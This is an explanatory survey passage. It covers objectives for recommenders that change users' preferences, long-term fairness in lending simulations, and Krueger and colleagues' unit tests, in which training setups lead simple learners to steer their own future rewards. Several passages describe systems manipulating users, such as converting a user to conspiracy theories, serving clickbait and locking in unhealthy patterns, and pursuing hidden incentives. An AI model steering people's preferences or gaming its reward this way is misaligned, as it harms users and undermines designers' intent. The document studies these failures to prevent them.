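Shirali (2025), in *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences*, studies how far ahead users must look to steer an algorithm towards what they really want. The model assumes that a user decides rationally whether to engage with an item, but impulse determines for how long. Suppose someone at work wants calm music but gets absorbed in a favourite singer, listening for 20 minutes at a time instead of 10 (invented figures). A platform that maximises listening time will keep offering the singer unless the user declines at least half the time. Each refusal gives up some enjoyment now in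 return for better recommendations later, so refusing is worthwhile only for users who look ahead beyond a critical horizon. Other users end up serving the algorithm's objective. Shirali finds that a signal that takes a little effort, such as an extra click with no direct benefit, can shorten this critical horizon considerably. The model holds users' interests fixed during a session, so it doesn't cover users like Bob, whose interests change.

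### Eight candidate objectives

Carroll and colleagues compare eight ways to decide whose ratings count. Besides Bob and the clickbait reader, they use a case adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984). In it, a man named Derek wants above all to be a poet, even if it wouldn't make him happy, but he isn't pursuing it. An AI assistant could motivate him to start, but once he lived as a poet, he would hate it.

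In the table, R(θ, t) is the rating that a person in state of mind θ gives to step t, and sums run over all H steps. P₀ is the probability under inaction. The last three columns show what the best policy does when Bob starts from his original views.

| Objective | Quantity to maximise, on average | Bob | Derek | Clickbait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | Σ R(θ_t, t) | Push | Leave alone | Last step only |
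| Final reward | Σ R(θ_H, t) | Push | Encourage until the last step | Never |
| Initial reward | Σ R(θ₀, t) | Leave alone | Encourage | Always |
| Natural shifts reward | Σ_t Σ_θ P₀(θ_t = θ) R(θ, t) | Leave alone | Encourage | Always |
| Constrained real-time reward | Σ R(θ_t, t), with no influence allowed | Leave alone | Leave alone | Never |
| Myopic reward | R(θ_t, t), current step only | Leave alone | Encourage | While readers trust the site |
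| Privileged reward | Σ R(θ*, t) for a chosen θ* | Depends on θ* | Depends on θ* | Depends on θ* |
| ParetoUD | No sum: must match or beat inaction under every reachable θ | Leave alone | Leave alone | Never |

These are toy cases in which the designer knows every reward function and how it changes. They prove that each objective can fail, but they don't show how often it would. Learning people's preferences from data would make the problem harder.

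**Real-time reward** is appealing because the person living through a moment seems the right judge of it. Recommenders trained by reinforcement learning on clicks come close to this objective, since each click reflects the user's tastes at the time. Bob's case is the counterexample, though a defender could answer that if the converted Bob really gets 100 from each step, converting him is right. That answer assumes that we can add up wellbeing over time and compare ratings between two versions of a person. Letting the original Bob enlarge his −100 until it outweighed any future gains wouldn't help, because the converted Bob could raise his 100 in response, and so on without end.

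In another example, maximizing real-time reward leads the system to act against a preference that the person holds both before and after being changed. The original person rates inaction 5 and a push 0, while the changed person rates inaction 25 and a push 20, so both prefer inaction by five points. Yet over ten steps, inaction totals 50, whereas pushing at every step but the last totals 185, because the changed person rates everything higher. That person may be happier or may just give higher numbers. Carroll and colleagues would respect the shared preference for inaction. They warn of a similar problem when a system adds up a whole society's preferences over time. The policy with the highest total may begin with actions that everyone dislikes, if those actions bring people's later preferences into agreement.

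**Final reward** evaluates the whole history by the person's final preferences, on the grounds that people often understand their interests better in hindsight. But it gives no weight to earlier objections, so converting Bob scores higher than not converting him, 100 to 10, even at a horizon of one step. Oddly, the best policy for Derek keeps him writing poetry until the last step and then stops encouraging him, so that he becomes ambitious again and approves of the years he spent unhappy. The usual way of training chatbots on human ratings resembles this objective, since people rate a reply after it has affected them.

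**Initial reward** uses the preferences the person had at the start. The original Bob would be safe, because converting him couldn't improve the score. But if Bob were already a conspiracy theorist when the designers learned his preferences, the best policy would keep showing him the content, and would convert him again if he recovered. Carroll and colleagues call this *reward lock-in*, adapting a term that other writers use for whole societies whose values become fixed. They also imagine a therapy chatbot trained on the initial preferences of a user who endorses unhealthy thought patterns. It may encourage those patterns even if he would have come to question them. Updating the preferences from time to time may not help, because a locked-in user will ask for more of the same.

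Optimizing initial reward can also push people away from their starting preferences, as Derek's case shows. Ambitious Derek wants to be a poet, so the system makes him one, but living as a poet makes him averse to it. By his own later ratings, he loses 10 at every step. Carroll and colleagues show that such losses can be arbitrarily large.

A cooking game shows how a system can manage someone's preferences under either real-time or initial reward. A robot and a person make soup together, and each plate takes three onions. The person initially enjoys only delivering plates, but doing any task makes them enjoy it more. Under real-time reward, the robot has reason to block the plates until the person starts delivering onions, since the person can then enjoy three times as many deliveries. Under initial reward, it has reason to stop the person from ever delivering an onion, because they might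 come to enjoy it.

**Natural shifts reward** is meant to avoid lock-in by using the preferences the person would have had at each moment without the system. It gives the system no credit for helping someone develop further than they would have alone. It also fails with Derek and the clickbait reader. Without the system, Derek would remain ambitious and the reader would still trust the site and click, so this reward favours poetry for Derek and clickbait for the reader.

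**Constrained real-time reward** maximises real-time reward while requiring the person's state of mind to develop exactly as it would if the system did nothing. This prevents influence by construction, but in most of the examples it also leaves inaction as the only option, and the system never nudges Diana.

**Myopic reward** counts only the current step, so the system gains nothing by changing someone's later ratings. It still has an incentive to show clickbait, which is rewarded immediately, and it becomes less capable at tasks that need planning.

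**Privileged reward** treats one state of mind, θ*, as the right judge. This is fine if the designers choose well, but the model doesn't determine which state they should choose. Some philosophers have suggested using the judgement of an ideally informed and impartial version of the person, but nobody can consult that version. Even once θ* is chosen, the best policy may change the person into someone with different preferences, as when the designers choose the ambitious Derek as the judge.

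### Beating inaction for everyone the person could become

Carroll and colleagues' own proposal, ParetoUD, evaluates policies under every reachable θ instead of choosing one. A policy is *unambiguously desirable* (the UD in the name) if its expected total reward under each θ is at least as high as that of doing nothing. From these policies, the designer picks one such that no other is better under some θ without being worse under another.

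The rule builds on a debate about nudges. L. A. Paul and Cass Sunstein proposed in 2019 that a nudge is legitimate if the person judges themselves better off afterwards. Richard Pettigrew objected that the nudge might have manipulated that judgement, and suggested requiring the person's approval both before and after the nudge. ParetoUD applies this test to long sequences of actions and every state of mind they could produce. It doesn't need to compare one self's points with another's, so the generous rater in the earlier example gains no advantage.

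It can also permit real help. Suppose Taylor is stuck between becoming a cook and becoming a teacher, and an assistant could talk Taylor into either. Taylor would afterwards prefer whichever career the assistant had encouraged, but every version of Taylor agrees that staying stuck is the worst outcome, so the assistant is allowed to encourage either one.

The rule can make the system too cautious. It stops the system from pushing Bob, but it also rules out nudging Diana, because tired Diana would veto it. *Constructive Alignment* argues that the rule would often recommend inaction in real settings. The rule also gives a veto to selves that nobody would want to create. Suppose the assistant could talk Taylor into being content with indecision. That version of Taylor would block both careers, even if the assistant never brought it about. Carroll and colleagues suggest that when no option is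 better than inaction for everyone, designers should ask whether to build the system at all.

### What counts as doing nothing

The definition of influence and several of the objectives depend on the inaction baseline, as do many penalties for side effects. A personal trainer can stay silent, but a feed has to show something, so it has no obvious baseline. Researchers have used posts in reverse chronological order, random recommendations, a different recommender and no platform at all as baselines. Carroll and colleagues admit their choice of honest news as inaction in the clickbait case is somewhat arbitrary.

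The choice of baseline can change which feed ParetoUD favors, because the rule protects the existing one. Suppose a site already runs on clickbait and we take that as the baseline. Readers who still trust the site rate clickbait higher than news at every step, so a switch to honest news leaves them worse off by their own ratings and fails ParetoUD. If news is the baseline instead, a switch to clickbait fails because disillusioned readers object.

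Removing the system from one person's life doesn't always give us the baseline either. In *Reactive Users vs. Social Recommender Systems*, Mollabagher and Naghizadeh (2025) model users who click less once their opinions have drifted too far from where they started. Opinions lie between −1 and 1. A click moves the user's opinion to αx₀ + βn + (1 − α − β)u, where x₀ is their original opinion, n the average opinion of their neighbours and u the recommended content. Without a click, the recommended content has no direct effect, and its weight is split between the other two terms in proportion to α and β. If the content and the neighbours' opinions are far enough from the user's own, the chance of a click falls towards zero, but the system can still influence the user through the neighbours.

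Suppose α = 0.4 and β = 0.3 (invented figures), everyone starts at 0, and the feed always recommends content at 1. If everyone clicks, opinions settle at about 0.43. One user in a large network who stops clicking settles at about 0.18, and without the feed everyone would stay at 0. Comparing that user with the others gives an estimated effect of 0.25, but the feed moved opinions by 0.43.

Even a well-measured baseline may be a poor standard. *Constructive Alignment* concedes that comparing a system's effects with no intervention is not enough when people's existing preferences reflect addiction or discrimination, because leaving these preferences alone may harm the people who hold them.

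### A budget for influence

The same paper proposes to allow influence but limit its amount. Designers choose a baseline policy π₀, which need not be inaction, and a measure of distance d between states of mind. The gap at time t is

Δ(t) = d(average θ_t under the system's policy, average θ_t under π₀).

The system may then pursue its estimate of the person's wellbeing as long as the gaps add up to no more than a budget B and no single gap exceeds a cap δ_max.

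The budget is more flexible than ParetoUD. If Diana's state of mind is 0 when tired and 1 when energised, with inaction as the baseline and a cap of 1, a budget of 3 allows three energised steps, where ParetoUD allowed none. The budget also restrains systems with long horizons, because a longer run of pushes uses it up. But Bob's case has the same structure as Diana's, so the same budget allows him three steps as a conspiracy theorist. The budget measures how far a person has moved but not whether the move was good for them, which is how Bob and Diana differ.

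The formulas also have consequences that the paper doesn't discuss. A lasting change counts again at every step, so someone who moves by 0.1 and stays there exhausts a budget of 3 in 30 steps. Over long periods, a fixed budget therefore rules out any permanent change, including a welcome one. The cap is meant to limit the speed of change, but it limits the size of the gap, so a system could open the whole permitted gap in one step. Because Δ(t) compares averages, a policy that moved half its users to the left and half equally far to the right could produce no gap. Carroll and colleagues' definition of influence, which compares whole distributions, would detect this.

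Other constraints in the proposal help with some of these problems. One requires that the system not increase factual error in the beliefs that shape a person's preferences. If the conspiracy theories are false, this constraint would distinguish Bob from Diana, using information that their ratings don't contain. Another requires that the person still endorse the whole course of events at the end. A converted Bob would endorse it, so this constraint has the same weakness as final reward.

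The paper does not specify the size of the budget, the distance measure or the baseline. Checking compliance would also require measuring people's preferences repeatedly, and people's answers depend on how they are asked. In experiments by Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, people favoured a medical treatment more when its results were given as survival rates rather than death rates, though the probabilities were the same. A change in a survey's wording could therefore be mistaken for a change in people's preferences.

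## Models and simulations of lending: fairness over the long run

Credit scores are easier to measure than preferences, and lenders change them too. Borrowers usually gain points when they repay a loan and lose them when they default, so today's approvals affect who qualifies later. Lending has become the standard test case for *long-term fairness*, which judges fairness between groups by the population that results from the decisions. Almost all of the research uses models and simulations. To measure lasting harm on real applicants, a lender would have to deploy decision rules it expected to fail. In *Simulating Eutopia*, Palit, Das and colleagues (2026) consider this unethical and contrary to fair-lending rules.

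### Four meanings of fairness

Suppose 100 people from each of two groups apply for loans, and 50 applicants in group A and 80 in group B would repay. Under *equal acceptance rates* (demographic parity), the lender approves the same number from each group, say 60. Under *equal acceptance among the creditworthy* (equality of opportunity), the lender approves the same share of those who would repay (the true positive rate). If that share is 80%, the lender approves 40 of the 50 in group A and 64 of the 80 in group B. *Equal outcomes* is measured by how the groups fare after the lending decisions, for example by their average wealth or credit score.

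*Priority to the worst-off group*, an idea from the philosopher John Rawls, judges a policy by how well the worse-off group does on whichever of these measures the designers choose. It differs from equality when a lender could close a gap by refusing more people from the better-off group, which would do nothing for the worse-off one.

### Two ways to add fairness to a reward

A designer can combine profit and fairness in a weighted sum. Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026), in *The Delayed Societal Cost of Unfairness*, have the lender minimise

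(1 − λ) × lender's loss + λ × unfairness,

where λ runs from 0 (only the lender's loss counts) to 1 (only fairness counts). Each λ gives a policy that no other policy beats on one goal without doing worse on the other, at least on the data used to choose it. Someone has to pick λ, and its meaning depends on the units. A weight of 0.2 has one effect if the loss is in dollars and another if it is in thousands of dollars.

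The Lagrangian method lets designers set a limit on unfairness instead, and training finds the weight. The learner maximises

reward − γ × gap between the groups,

and after each round the algorithm adjusts γ, the *multiplier*, in proportion to how far the gap exceeds the limit, without letting it fall below zero. With a limit of 0.05 and a step size of 0.1, a gap of 0.25 raises γ by 0.02 per round, and a gap of 0.01 lowers it by 0.004. If the gap stays under the limit long enough, γ reaches zero and the learner goes back to maximising profit alone.

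### How a fairness rule can lower credit scores

Liu, Dean and colleagues (2018), in *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning*, asked what fairness rules do to the scores of the group they are meant to help. In their simulations, a repaid loan adds 75 points to the borrower's score, a default removes 150, and a rejection changes nothing. For a borrower who repays with probability p, the average change is

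75p − 150(1 − p) = 225p − 150,

which is positive only if p is above two-thirds. If a default costs the bank four times what a repaid loan earns, its average profit is p − 4(1 − p) = 5p − 4, in units of the profit on one repaid loan. The bank therefore breaks even at 80%. Applicants between 67% and 80% would gain from a loan on average, but a bank that maximises profit turns them down.

Take an invented group A with these 100 applicants:

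| Applicants | Chance of repaying | Average score change per loan | Average profit per loan |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 90% | +52.5 | +0.50 |
| 20 | 75% | +18.75 | −0.25 |
| 20 | 60% | −15 | −1.00 |
| 40 | 40% | −60 | −2.00 |

If the bank approves only the best 20 applicants, the group's average score rises by 10.5 points. Approving the best 40 raises it by 14.25 points, the largest possible gain. Each further loan lowers the average, and once the bank approves more than about 79 applicants, the average is lower than if the group had received no loans.

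In group B, 85 of every 100 applicants have a 95% chance of repaying, and the other 15 have a 40% chance. The bank wants to approve the 85. If acceptance rates must be equal, the bank has to choose one rate for both groups, and the most profitable rate depends on how large group A is.

| Bank's rule | If A is half of all applicants | If A is a fifth of all applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Profit only | Approves 20% of A, score +10.5 | Approves 20% of A, score +10.5 |
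| Equal acceptance rates | Approves 40% of A, score +14.25 | Approves 85% of A, score −3.75 |
| Equal acceptance among the creditworthy | Approves 40% of A, score +14.25 | Approves 60% of A, score +11.25 |

When A is half of the applicants, bad loans to A are expensive, so a bank that must accept both groups at the same rate cuts its lending to B and settles on a rate between the two it would otherwise choose. When A is a small minority, the bank would rather make some bad loans to A than refuse many good customers in B. Equal acceptance rates therefore give A its best possible result in the first case and damage its credit in the second. Liu and colleagues prove more generally that if lending to A at B's rate would lower A's scores, equal acceptance rates harm A whenever A is a small enough share of the population.

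They then used 301,536 American credit scores from 2003. Black applicants made up 18% of the population and white applicants the rest. When a default cost the bank four times the profit on a repaid loan, equal acceptance rates lowered the average score of Black applicants. Equal acceptance rates among creditworthy applicants raised it by about as much as profit maximisation did. When a default cost ten times as much as the profit on a repaid loan, the bank needed a 91% chance of repayment to break even. It therefore lent so cautiously that neither fairness rule lowered the average.

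Equality of opportunity isn't the safer rule in general, however. Liu and colleagues show that it can also lead to too much lending. It can even make the bank approve fewer people in the disadvantaged group than it would if it only maximized profit, which can happen when some members of the group are almost certain to repay and many are not. They conclude that the two rules can't be ranked in general without knowing the groups' score distributions.

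Profit maximisation never lowers a group's average score in this model, but only because the bank's break-even point is higher than the borrower's. If a default cost the bank just 1.5 times what a repaid loan earned, as might happen at high interest rates, the bank would break even on borrowers with a 60% chance of repaying. It would then profit from lending to people with a 60 to 67% chance of repaying, even though their scores would fall on average.

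Fairness rules look better if the bank underestimates the scores of everyone in the disadvantaged group. The bank then lends too little to that group, so a rule that increases lending can help it more before the extra loans start to do harm.

Liu and colleagues also suggest rewarding the outcome directly, by choosing the policy that most raises the disadvantaged group's average score without losing more than a fixed amount of profit. In the example, the bank would approve 40% of group A regardless of how many applicants A had, and its profit per 100 applicants from A would fall from 10 to 5. *Enforcing Delayed-Impact Fairness Guarantees* (2022) similarly trains a classifier to be as accurate as possible subject to limits on a measure of delayed impact for each person in the data. Both methods need a reliable estimate of how a loan affects the borrower.

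### What changes over many rounds

Liu and colleagues modelled a single round of loans. *ML-fairness-gym* (Srinivasan, 2020) describes simulations by Alexander D'Amour and colleagues at Google that ran the same lending problem for many steps, with applicants returning after their scores had changed. The lender that equalised acceptance rates among creditworthy applicants again lent too much to the disadvantaged group, and the gap in credit scores grew wider than under profit maximisation. But the disadvantaged group also received far more loans. Whether the rule helped the group depends on whether we measure welfare by credit scores or by access to credit, and Liu's one-round model tracks only scores.

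They also find that equality in every round does not guarantee equality overall. Suppose a lender approves 50% of creditworthy applicants from both groups in the first year and 90% from both in the second (invented figures). Group A has 80 creditworthy applicants in the first year and 20 in the second, while group B has 20 and then 80. Over the two years, the lender approves 58 of A's 100 creditworthy applicants and 82 of B's. An auditor who checked each year separately would find no disparity. Numbers like these are likely when the lender's decisions affect who becomes creditworthy and when.

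### When the fairer policy also costs the lender less

Designers usually present fairness as a cost to the lender. Valdrighi and colleagues tested whether this still holds when each policy is applied to the population its own decisions have produced. They used the weighted sum to choose policies on existing data, let each policy change applicants' scores for one round, and then compared the policies again.

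The result depends on applicants near the break-even point. Suppose again that a repaid loan earns 1 and a default costs 4. Lending to someone with an 80% chance of repaying then breaks even on average, so a bank that looks only at today's data has no reason to prefer approval. But if the borrower repays and their chance rises to 90%, the next loan earns 0.5 on average. If they default, the bank refuses them next time and loses nothing more. Approving this person is therefore worth 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4 to the bank in the next round, while rejecting them is worth nothing.

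Valdrighi and colleagues prove that very small fairness weights can be improved on if approving disadvantaged applicants at the break-even point leaves them less costly to the lender than rejecting them would. For each such weight, some larger weight is at least as good for both the lender and fairness, and better for one of them. This holds when fairness means priority to the worst-off group, because a higher weight then never reduces any group's acceptance rate. If fairness means equality, a higher weight can also make the lender refuse good applicants from the advantaged group. The result then also requires that the lender gain more on the disadvantaged group than it loses through those refusals, and that the disadvantaged group not overtake the advantaged one.

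Their tests on the 2003 credit scores show both cases. When the goal was priority to the worst-off and a default removed 150 points, every weight below about 0.09 was a mistake in this sense if repayment added 37.5 points. That limit rose to about 0.19 when repayment added 75 points and 0.27 when it added 150. At those weights, the cutoff for Black applicants fell from about 655 to 620, 580 and 550 respectively, while the cutoff for white applicants did not move. When the goal was equality and repayment added 75 points, the lender raised the white cutoff from about 600 to 700 at a weight near 0.4. White applicants were the large majority, and the lender did best by ignoring fairness.

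The comparison counts the lender's losses only on the changed population, not on the first round of loans that changed it. Those first-round losses are tiny near the break-even point, but lowering the cutoff by 75 or 100 points admits many applicants well below that point. Counting both rounds might weaken the case for a large weight.

A lender's gain also doesn't mean that borrowers gained. In these tests, a default cost the lender five times what a repaid loan earned, so the lender broke even on a single loan when the chance of repayment was 83%. When repayment added only 37.5 points to a borrower's score, a loan raised the score on average if the chance of repayment was above 80%. Both sides gain from extra loans between 80% and 83%, but below 80% the borrowers' average score falls.

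The problem is worse for a lender that scores itself on accuracy, counting it as an error to refuse someone who would have repaid. An applicant with a 50% chance of repaying is the hardest to judge, because either decision is wrong half the time. If the lender approves the applicant and they default, their chance of repaying might drop to 10%, and rejecting them next time would then be wrong only 10% of the time. The lender becomes more accurate by making the applicant worse off, much as the forecaster in the earlier example lowered its error by making customers more alike. Valdrighi and colleagues tested an extreme version in which scores could fall after a default but never rise. As the fairness weight increased from zero, Black applicants became less likely to repay and the lender's accuracy improved, while a lender scored on profit saw no improvement.

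### The price of fairness

The *price of fairness* is the share of the highest possible profit that a lender gives up by following the best fair policy:

1 − (profit of the best fair policy) / (profit of the best policy).

Jabbari and Wang (2026), in *Price of Fairness in Short-Term and Long-Term Algorithmic Selections*, study its worst case over all possible populations, for a model like Liu's. They count lending as fair if the groups' average scores afterwards differ by at most a small amount α. They sort applicants by whether a loan would, on average, make money for the lender and raise the applicant's score. With the figures used for group A, a loan does both if the chance of repayment is above 80% and neither if it is below 67%. Applicants in between are *investment candidates*, whose loans lose the lender money on average but raise their own scores.

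In a single round, the price can approach 100% as α shrinks, even if the two groups are almost identical. Suppose, for example, that nobody in either group can benefit from a loan except 1% of group A, whose loans would be profitable, and that the gap between the groups is already at the limit. Every profitable loan would widen the gap, so a lender that refuses to make harmful loans can make none at all, and gives up its whole profit because of a 1% difference between the groups.

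Jabbari and Wang prove that, over many rounds of lending, simple policies that prioritize raising borrowers' scores cost the lender little. An investment candidate with a 75% chance of repaying costs the lender 0.25 on average. If repayment lifts the chance to 90%, one further loan earns 0.5 on average, and 0.75 × 0.5 = 0.375 already more than covers the initial cost. The lender takes that loss once and can keep profiting for as long as the borrower returns. A long horizon gave the ranker in the opening example an incentive to narrow its users' tastes, but here it gives the lender an incentive to build up its customers' credit. This only works if the lender keeps those customers, because if they take their improved scores to a competitor, the competitor earns the later profits.

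### Eutopia: applicants who stop applying

In the models so far, people keep applying for loans no matter how the lender treats them. In Eutopia, a simulator that Palit and colleagues released in July 2026, people respond to how the lender has treated their group. It contains 12,000 men and 12,000 women with characteristics drawn from a well-known American income dataset, and the men start out wealthier. Each person has a loan size and a fixed chance of default that the lender never sees. At each step some people apply, the lender decides whom to approve, and borrowers who repay become wealthier. A group applies more often if it is wealthier than average, and each approval temporarily raises its application rate. The strength of this effect is the same for men and women, so it adds no bias of its own.

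Palit and colleagues compare two lenders that learn by reinforcement learning. One is an ordinary *policy gradient* learner, which shifts its policy towards whatever raised its reward. The other, from performative reinforcement learning, also estimates how its policy changes who applies. They ran each learner with profit as its only goal and with each of six fairness terms. The terms combine two definitions of fairness, equal acceptance among the creditworthy and equal wealth, with three additions to the reward: the sum of the two groups' results, the result of the worse-off group, or a penalty on the gap. Each term has a learned multiplier. Each learner trained for 1,000 episodes of 200 decisions and then ran for 3,000 more. The table gives averages over ten runs.

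| Learner and fairness term | Profit (millions) | Wealth gap | Men's wealth growth ÷ women's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, profit only | 1.09 | 3,138 | 10.4 |
| Ordinary, penalty on acceptance gap | 1.13 | 3,155 | 10.3 |
| Ordinary, penalty on wealth gap | 0.37 | 745 | 0.19 |
| Models reaction, profit only | 7.50 | 1,181 | 4.7 |
| Models reaction, penalty on acceptance gap | 7.44 | 1,087 | 4.0 |
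| Models reaction, penalty on wealth gap | 4.91 | 47 | 1.05 |

Penalising the acceptance gap achieved almost nothing. The learner soon approved creditworthy men and women at nearly equal rates, so the penalty's multiplier fell to its minimum and the learner then optimised for profit. But men were wealthier and applied more, and by the end they had received about four times as many loans per person as women. The wealth gap kept reopening, so a penalty on it stayed active throughout. With that penalty, the learner that modelled applicants' reactions almost closed the wealth gap and kept about two-thirds of the maximum profit.

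The rules also differed in whom they left out. Under equal acceptance among the creditworthy, between 15% and 26% of each group never received a loan. The share of women receiving a loan per episode peaked at 5 to 7% early on and, with the penalty on the acceptance gap, fell to 1.8%, while the share of men rose to between 9% and 12%. The lender treated creditworthy women equally, but fewer and fewer of them applied. Under the wealth-based rules, nearly everyone got a loan at some point. *Long-term Effects of Fairness Metrics on Population Dynamics*, which also simulates applicants who can give up, finds that the fairness rule affects which groups remain in the market. A rule built on a causal model of fairness kept their numbers more balanced.

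Rewarding outcomes did not always work. When the reward included the wealth of the worse-off group instead of a penalty on the gap, women's wealth grew about ten times as fast as men's, and the final gap was 3,082, nearly as large as under the ordinary profit-seeking rule. In principle, the rule should have switched to helping men once women had overtaken them. Palit and colleagues attribute the failure to a one-sided learning signal. If they are right, the problem was in the training rather than the criterion.

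The headline result calls for caution. A default in Eutopia leaves the borrower's wealth unchanged, so a loan can never make a borrower poorer, and the overlending that Liu and colleagues warned about cannot occur. Palit and colleagues say that their simulator reproduces the delayed impact of fairness, but it reproduces only a widening gap, with nobody becoming poorer. Results also varied greatly between runs, and the wealth gap of 47 has a standard deviation of 82. The ordinary learner earned only a seventh of the available profit even when it was rewarded only for profit, because it ended up approving nearly everyone. Some of the other learner's advantage may therefore come from better training rather than from modelling how applicants react.

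### Loans that were never made

Both kinds of learner in Eutopia get repayment data only for people they approve, so nobody finds out whether a rejected applicant would have repaid. Researchers call this the problem of *selective labels*, and it makes some fairness measures useless. Measuring whether creditworthy people in both groups are accepted at the same rate requires counting the creditworthy people the lender rejected. Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026) point out in *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* that if the lender counts only the people it accepted, the acceptance rate is 100% in both groups and the gap is zero by definition.

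A lender can try to predict whether rejected applicants would have repaid, but errors in those predictions distort the fairness measure in proportion to the share of applicants it rejects. If it rejects 60% of a group and underestimates the repayment rate of those rejected by 10 percentage points, it underestimates the whole group's rate by 6 points. A learner trained to shrink the measured gap between groups may exploit these errors without changing the true gap.

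The proposed method penalises the learner both for the estimated gap and for letting accepted and rejected applicants become too different. This pushes it to approve some doubtful applicants, whose repayments then improve its predictions. In a simulated lending market with credit scores from 1 to 10, three existing fairness methods that measured only accepted applicants left true gaps of 0.30 to 0.41, and a learner with no fairness goal left a gap of 0.38. The new method cut the gap to 0.03, slightly better than a learner that could see everyone's true repayment. However, the lender made much less money. Its funds started at 1,000 and averaged 1,246 under the new method, against about 1,630 under the others.

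The theory behind the method requires that anyone the lender might reject has had some chance of acceptance. This may be tolerable for small loans, but it is harder to accept when a default would ruin the borrower, or in bail decisions, which the same paper simulates. A milder version that always rejected applicants with less than a 25% chance of approval still kept the lending gap at 0.05. In a simulation of school admissions based on a Brazilian national exam, no method reached that level, not even the one with access to the true results, because students' starting points mattered more than any of the school's decisions.

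### What the models assume about borrowers

A rejection is lending's version of the inaction baseline, and the models disagree about what follows from it. They also disagree about defaults. These choices determine how good a risk someone must be before a loan leaves them better off, on average, than a rejection:

| Model | After repayment | After default | After rejection | Loan beats rejection above |
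|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | +75 points | −150 points | No change | 67% |
| Valdrighi and colleagues on delayed costs | +37.5, +75 or +150 points | −150 points | −50 points | 53%, 44% or 33% |
| Valdrighi and colleagues on selective labels | +1 step | −1 step | No change | 50% |
| Palit and colleagues | Wealth rises | No change in wealth | No change in wealth | 0% |

In Liu's model, lending to an applicant with a 55% chance of repaying is thus harmful overlending, whereas in the other three models refusing that applicant is a missed opportunity. Simulations can't settle which is right, because the answer is built into each one's assumptions. The 2003 credit data can't settle it either, because they show how many people in each group had each score and how often they fell behind on their debts, but not how a loan changed anyone's score compared with a refusal. The gain of 75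 points and the loss of 150 are therefore modelling choices.

Approval may give people the means to improve, or it may weaken their motivation to do so. VentureBeat's *Researchers investigate whether fairness constraints mitigate bias in algorithms* reports on a 2020 study that found fairness rules help only when the first effect is stronger, so the same rule can have opposite results in different settings.

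Some of the simulated policies might also be illegal. Many set a separate cutoff for each race or sex, but American regulation bars lenders from using certain sensitive information in any part of a lending decision, according to the Philadelphia Fed's *Advancing Fairness in Lending Through Machine Learning*. That paper instead examines using an applicant's neighbourhood to widen access to credit in poorer areas. A neighbourhood is only a rough substitute for group membership, so results derived with exact group cutoffs may not hold when lenders use neighbourhood instead.

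The models show that certain guarantees are impossible. A single counterexample, even one that doesn't resemble a real bank, refutes the claim that equal acceptance rates always help the disadvantaged group. The models also show that a lender or regulator would have to measure how a loan affects people close to the cutoff. Comparing the later finances of applicants just above and just below a real cutoff would give an estimate of this effect over the first year or two. Liu and colleagues expect that over longer periods, changes in the wider economy will outweigh the effect of the lender's decisions, which would make that effect hard to detect even in good records.

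## Experiments on small learners: when a hidden incentive is acted on

Even when steering provably raises the reward, a given training method may not find it. If a trained system does not steer its users, it may need more training, or the method may be one that would never lead it to steer. In the second case, Krueger and colleagues call the incentive *hidden*, meaning that it is present but not revealed to the learner.

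A classifier, for example, would score perfectly by memorising the answers to its test set. The incentive is present, but engineers hide it by keeping the test set out of training. A change elsewhere in training can still reveal a hidden incentive, even though the reward stays the same.

To observe this, Krueger and colleagues built two tasks so simple that a learner will almost certainly pursue any incentive revealed to it. They call these tasks unit tests, after the small checks that programmers run on single pieces of code. In both, steering improves only later scores, and the learner is supposed to care only about the current one, so it passes if it doesn't steer.

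### Two unit tests

In the forecasting test, the learner predicts two random numbers at every step and is penalized by the squared error of each forecast. Both numbers average zero. The first always has a variance of 1. The second has a variance of σ², unless the learner's forecast for the first number was above 0.5 on the previous step, in which case the second number is exactly zero.

Forecasting zero for both numbers gives the lowest loss now. Forecasting slightly more than 0.5 for the steady number adds about 0.25 to the current loss and removes σ² from the next one. If σ² is 1, a learner that does this at every step cuts its average loss from 2 to 1.25. This learner resembles the firm that forecast 1/2 to make its customers more predictable, but its benefit comes one step later.

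The other test is a prisoner's dilemma that the learner plays against its own previous move:

| | Defects now | Cooperates now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected last time | −1/2 | −1 |
| Cooperated last time | 1/2 | 0 |

Defecting always adds 1/2 to the current reward and subtracts 1 from the next. A learner that always defects averages −1/2 per step, and one that always cooperates averages 0. With a discount factor of zero, the learner should defect. Cooperation counts as failure here because it means giving up reward now to change the conditions the learner meets later.

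### Why short-sighted learners failed

Ordinary short-sighted learners passed both tests almost every time. Krueger and colleagues then added an outer loop, population-based training, which runs many learners in parallel and, at set intervals, replaces the worst-scoring fifth with copies of the best-scoring fifth. It also randomly varies settings such as the learning rate. The reward stayed the same, and the outer loop scored learners only on the last step of each interval. With large populations and short intervals, the learners often failed both tests.

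One cause is a longer effective horizon. If the interval is ten steps, a learner that cooperates on step nine gets the benefit on step ten, just before selection. Selection therefore favours learners that happened to cooperate earlier in the interval, even though each learner's own training doesn't count future rewards. As a check, Krueger and colleagues replaced the outer loop with one that adjusted the learners to raise their total reward over the interval. This produced cooperation only when the interval was longer than one step.

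Population-based training, however, produced cooperation even with an interval of one, because current and past actions are correlated. A learner that cooperates now probably also cooperated on the previous step, so it tends to be in the higher-reward row of the table. In an example adapted from the paper's appendix, five learners cooperate and score 0. One switches to defecting and scores 1/2, so selection replaces a cooperator with a copy of it. On the next step, the copy scores 1/2 because the previous move in its environment was cooperation, but the original scores −1/2. One step later, both defectors score −1/2 while the three cooperators still score 0, and selection starts replacing defectors with cooperators.

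The same correlation can mislead a learner with no outer loop. Q-learning, a standard method, estimates the value of each action, which is the action's average reward when future rewards are given no weight. If the previous move were equally likely to be cooperating or defecting, defecting would average 0 and cooperating −1/2. But the learner usually repeats its last move. Whenever its estimate for defecting is higher, it defects several times in a row, earning 1/2 the first time and −1/2 each time after, until that estimate falls below the one for cooperating.

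In three of five runs, the Q-learner kept cooperating 80 to 90% of the time. In the larger set of experiments, it failed in 10 of 30 runs, and the problem still appeared in longer runs of 50,000 steps. These failures depended on a special start, in which Krueger and colleagues fixed the previous move as cooperation and gave the learner one artificial memory of losing 1/2 by defecting. Without such a start, it always learned to defect. The experiments therefore show that Q-learning can fail this way, but they don't show that it commonly does.

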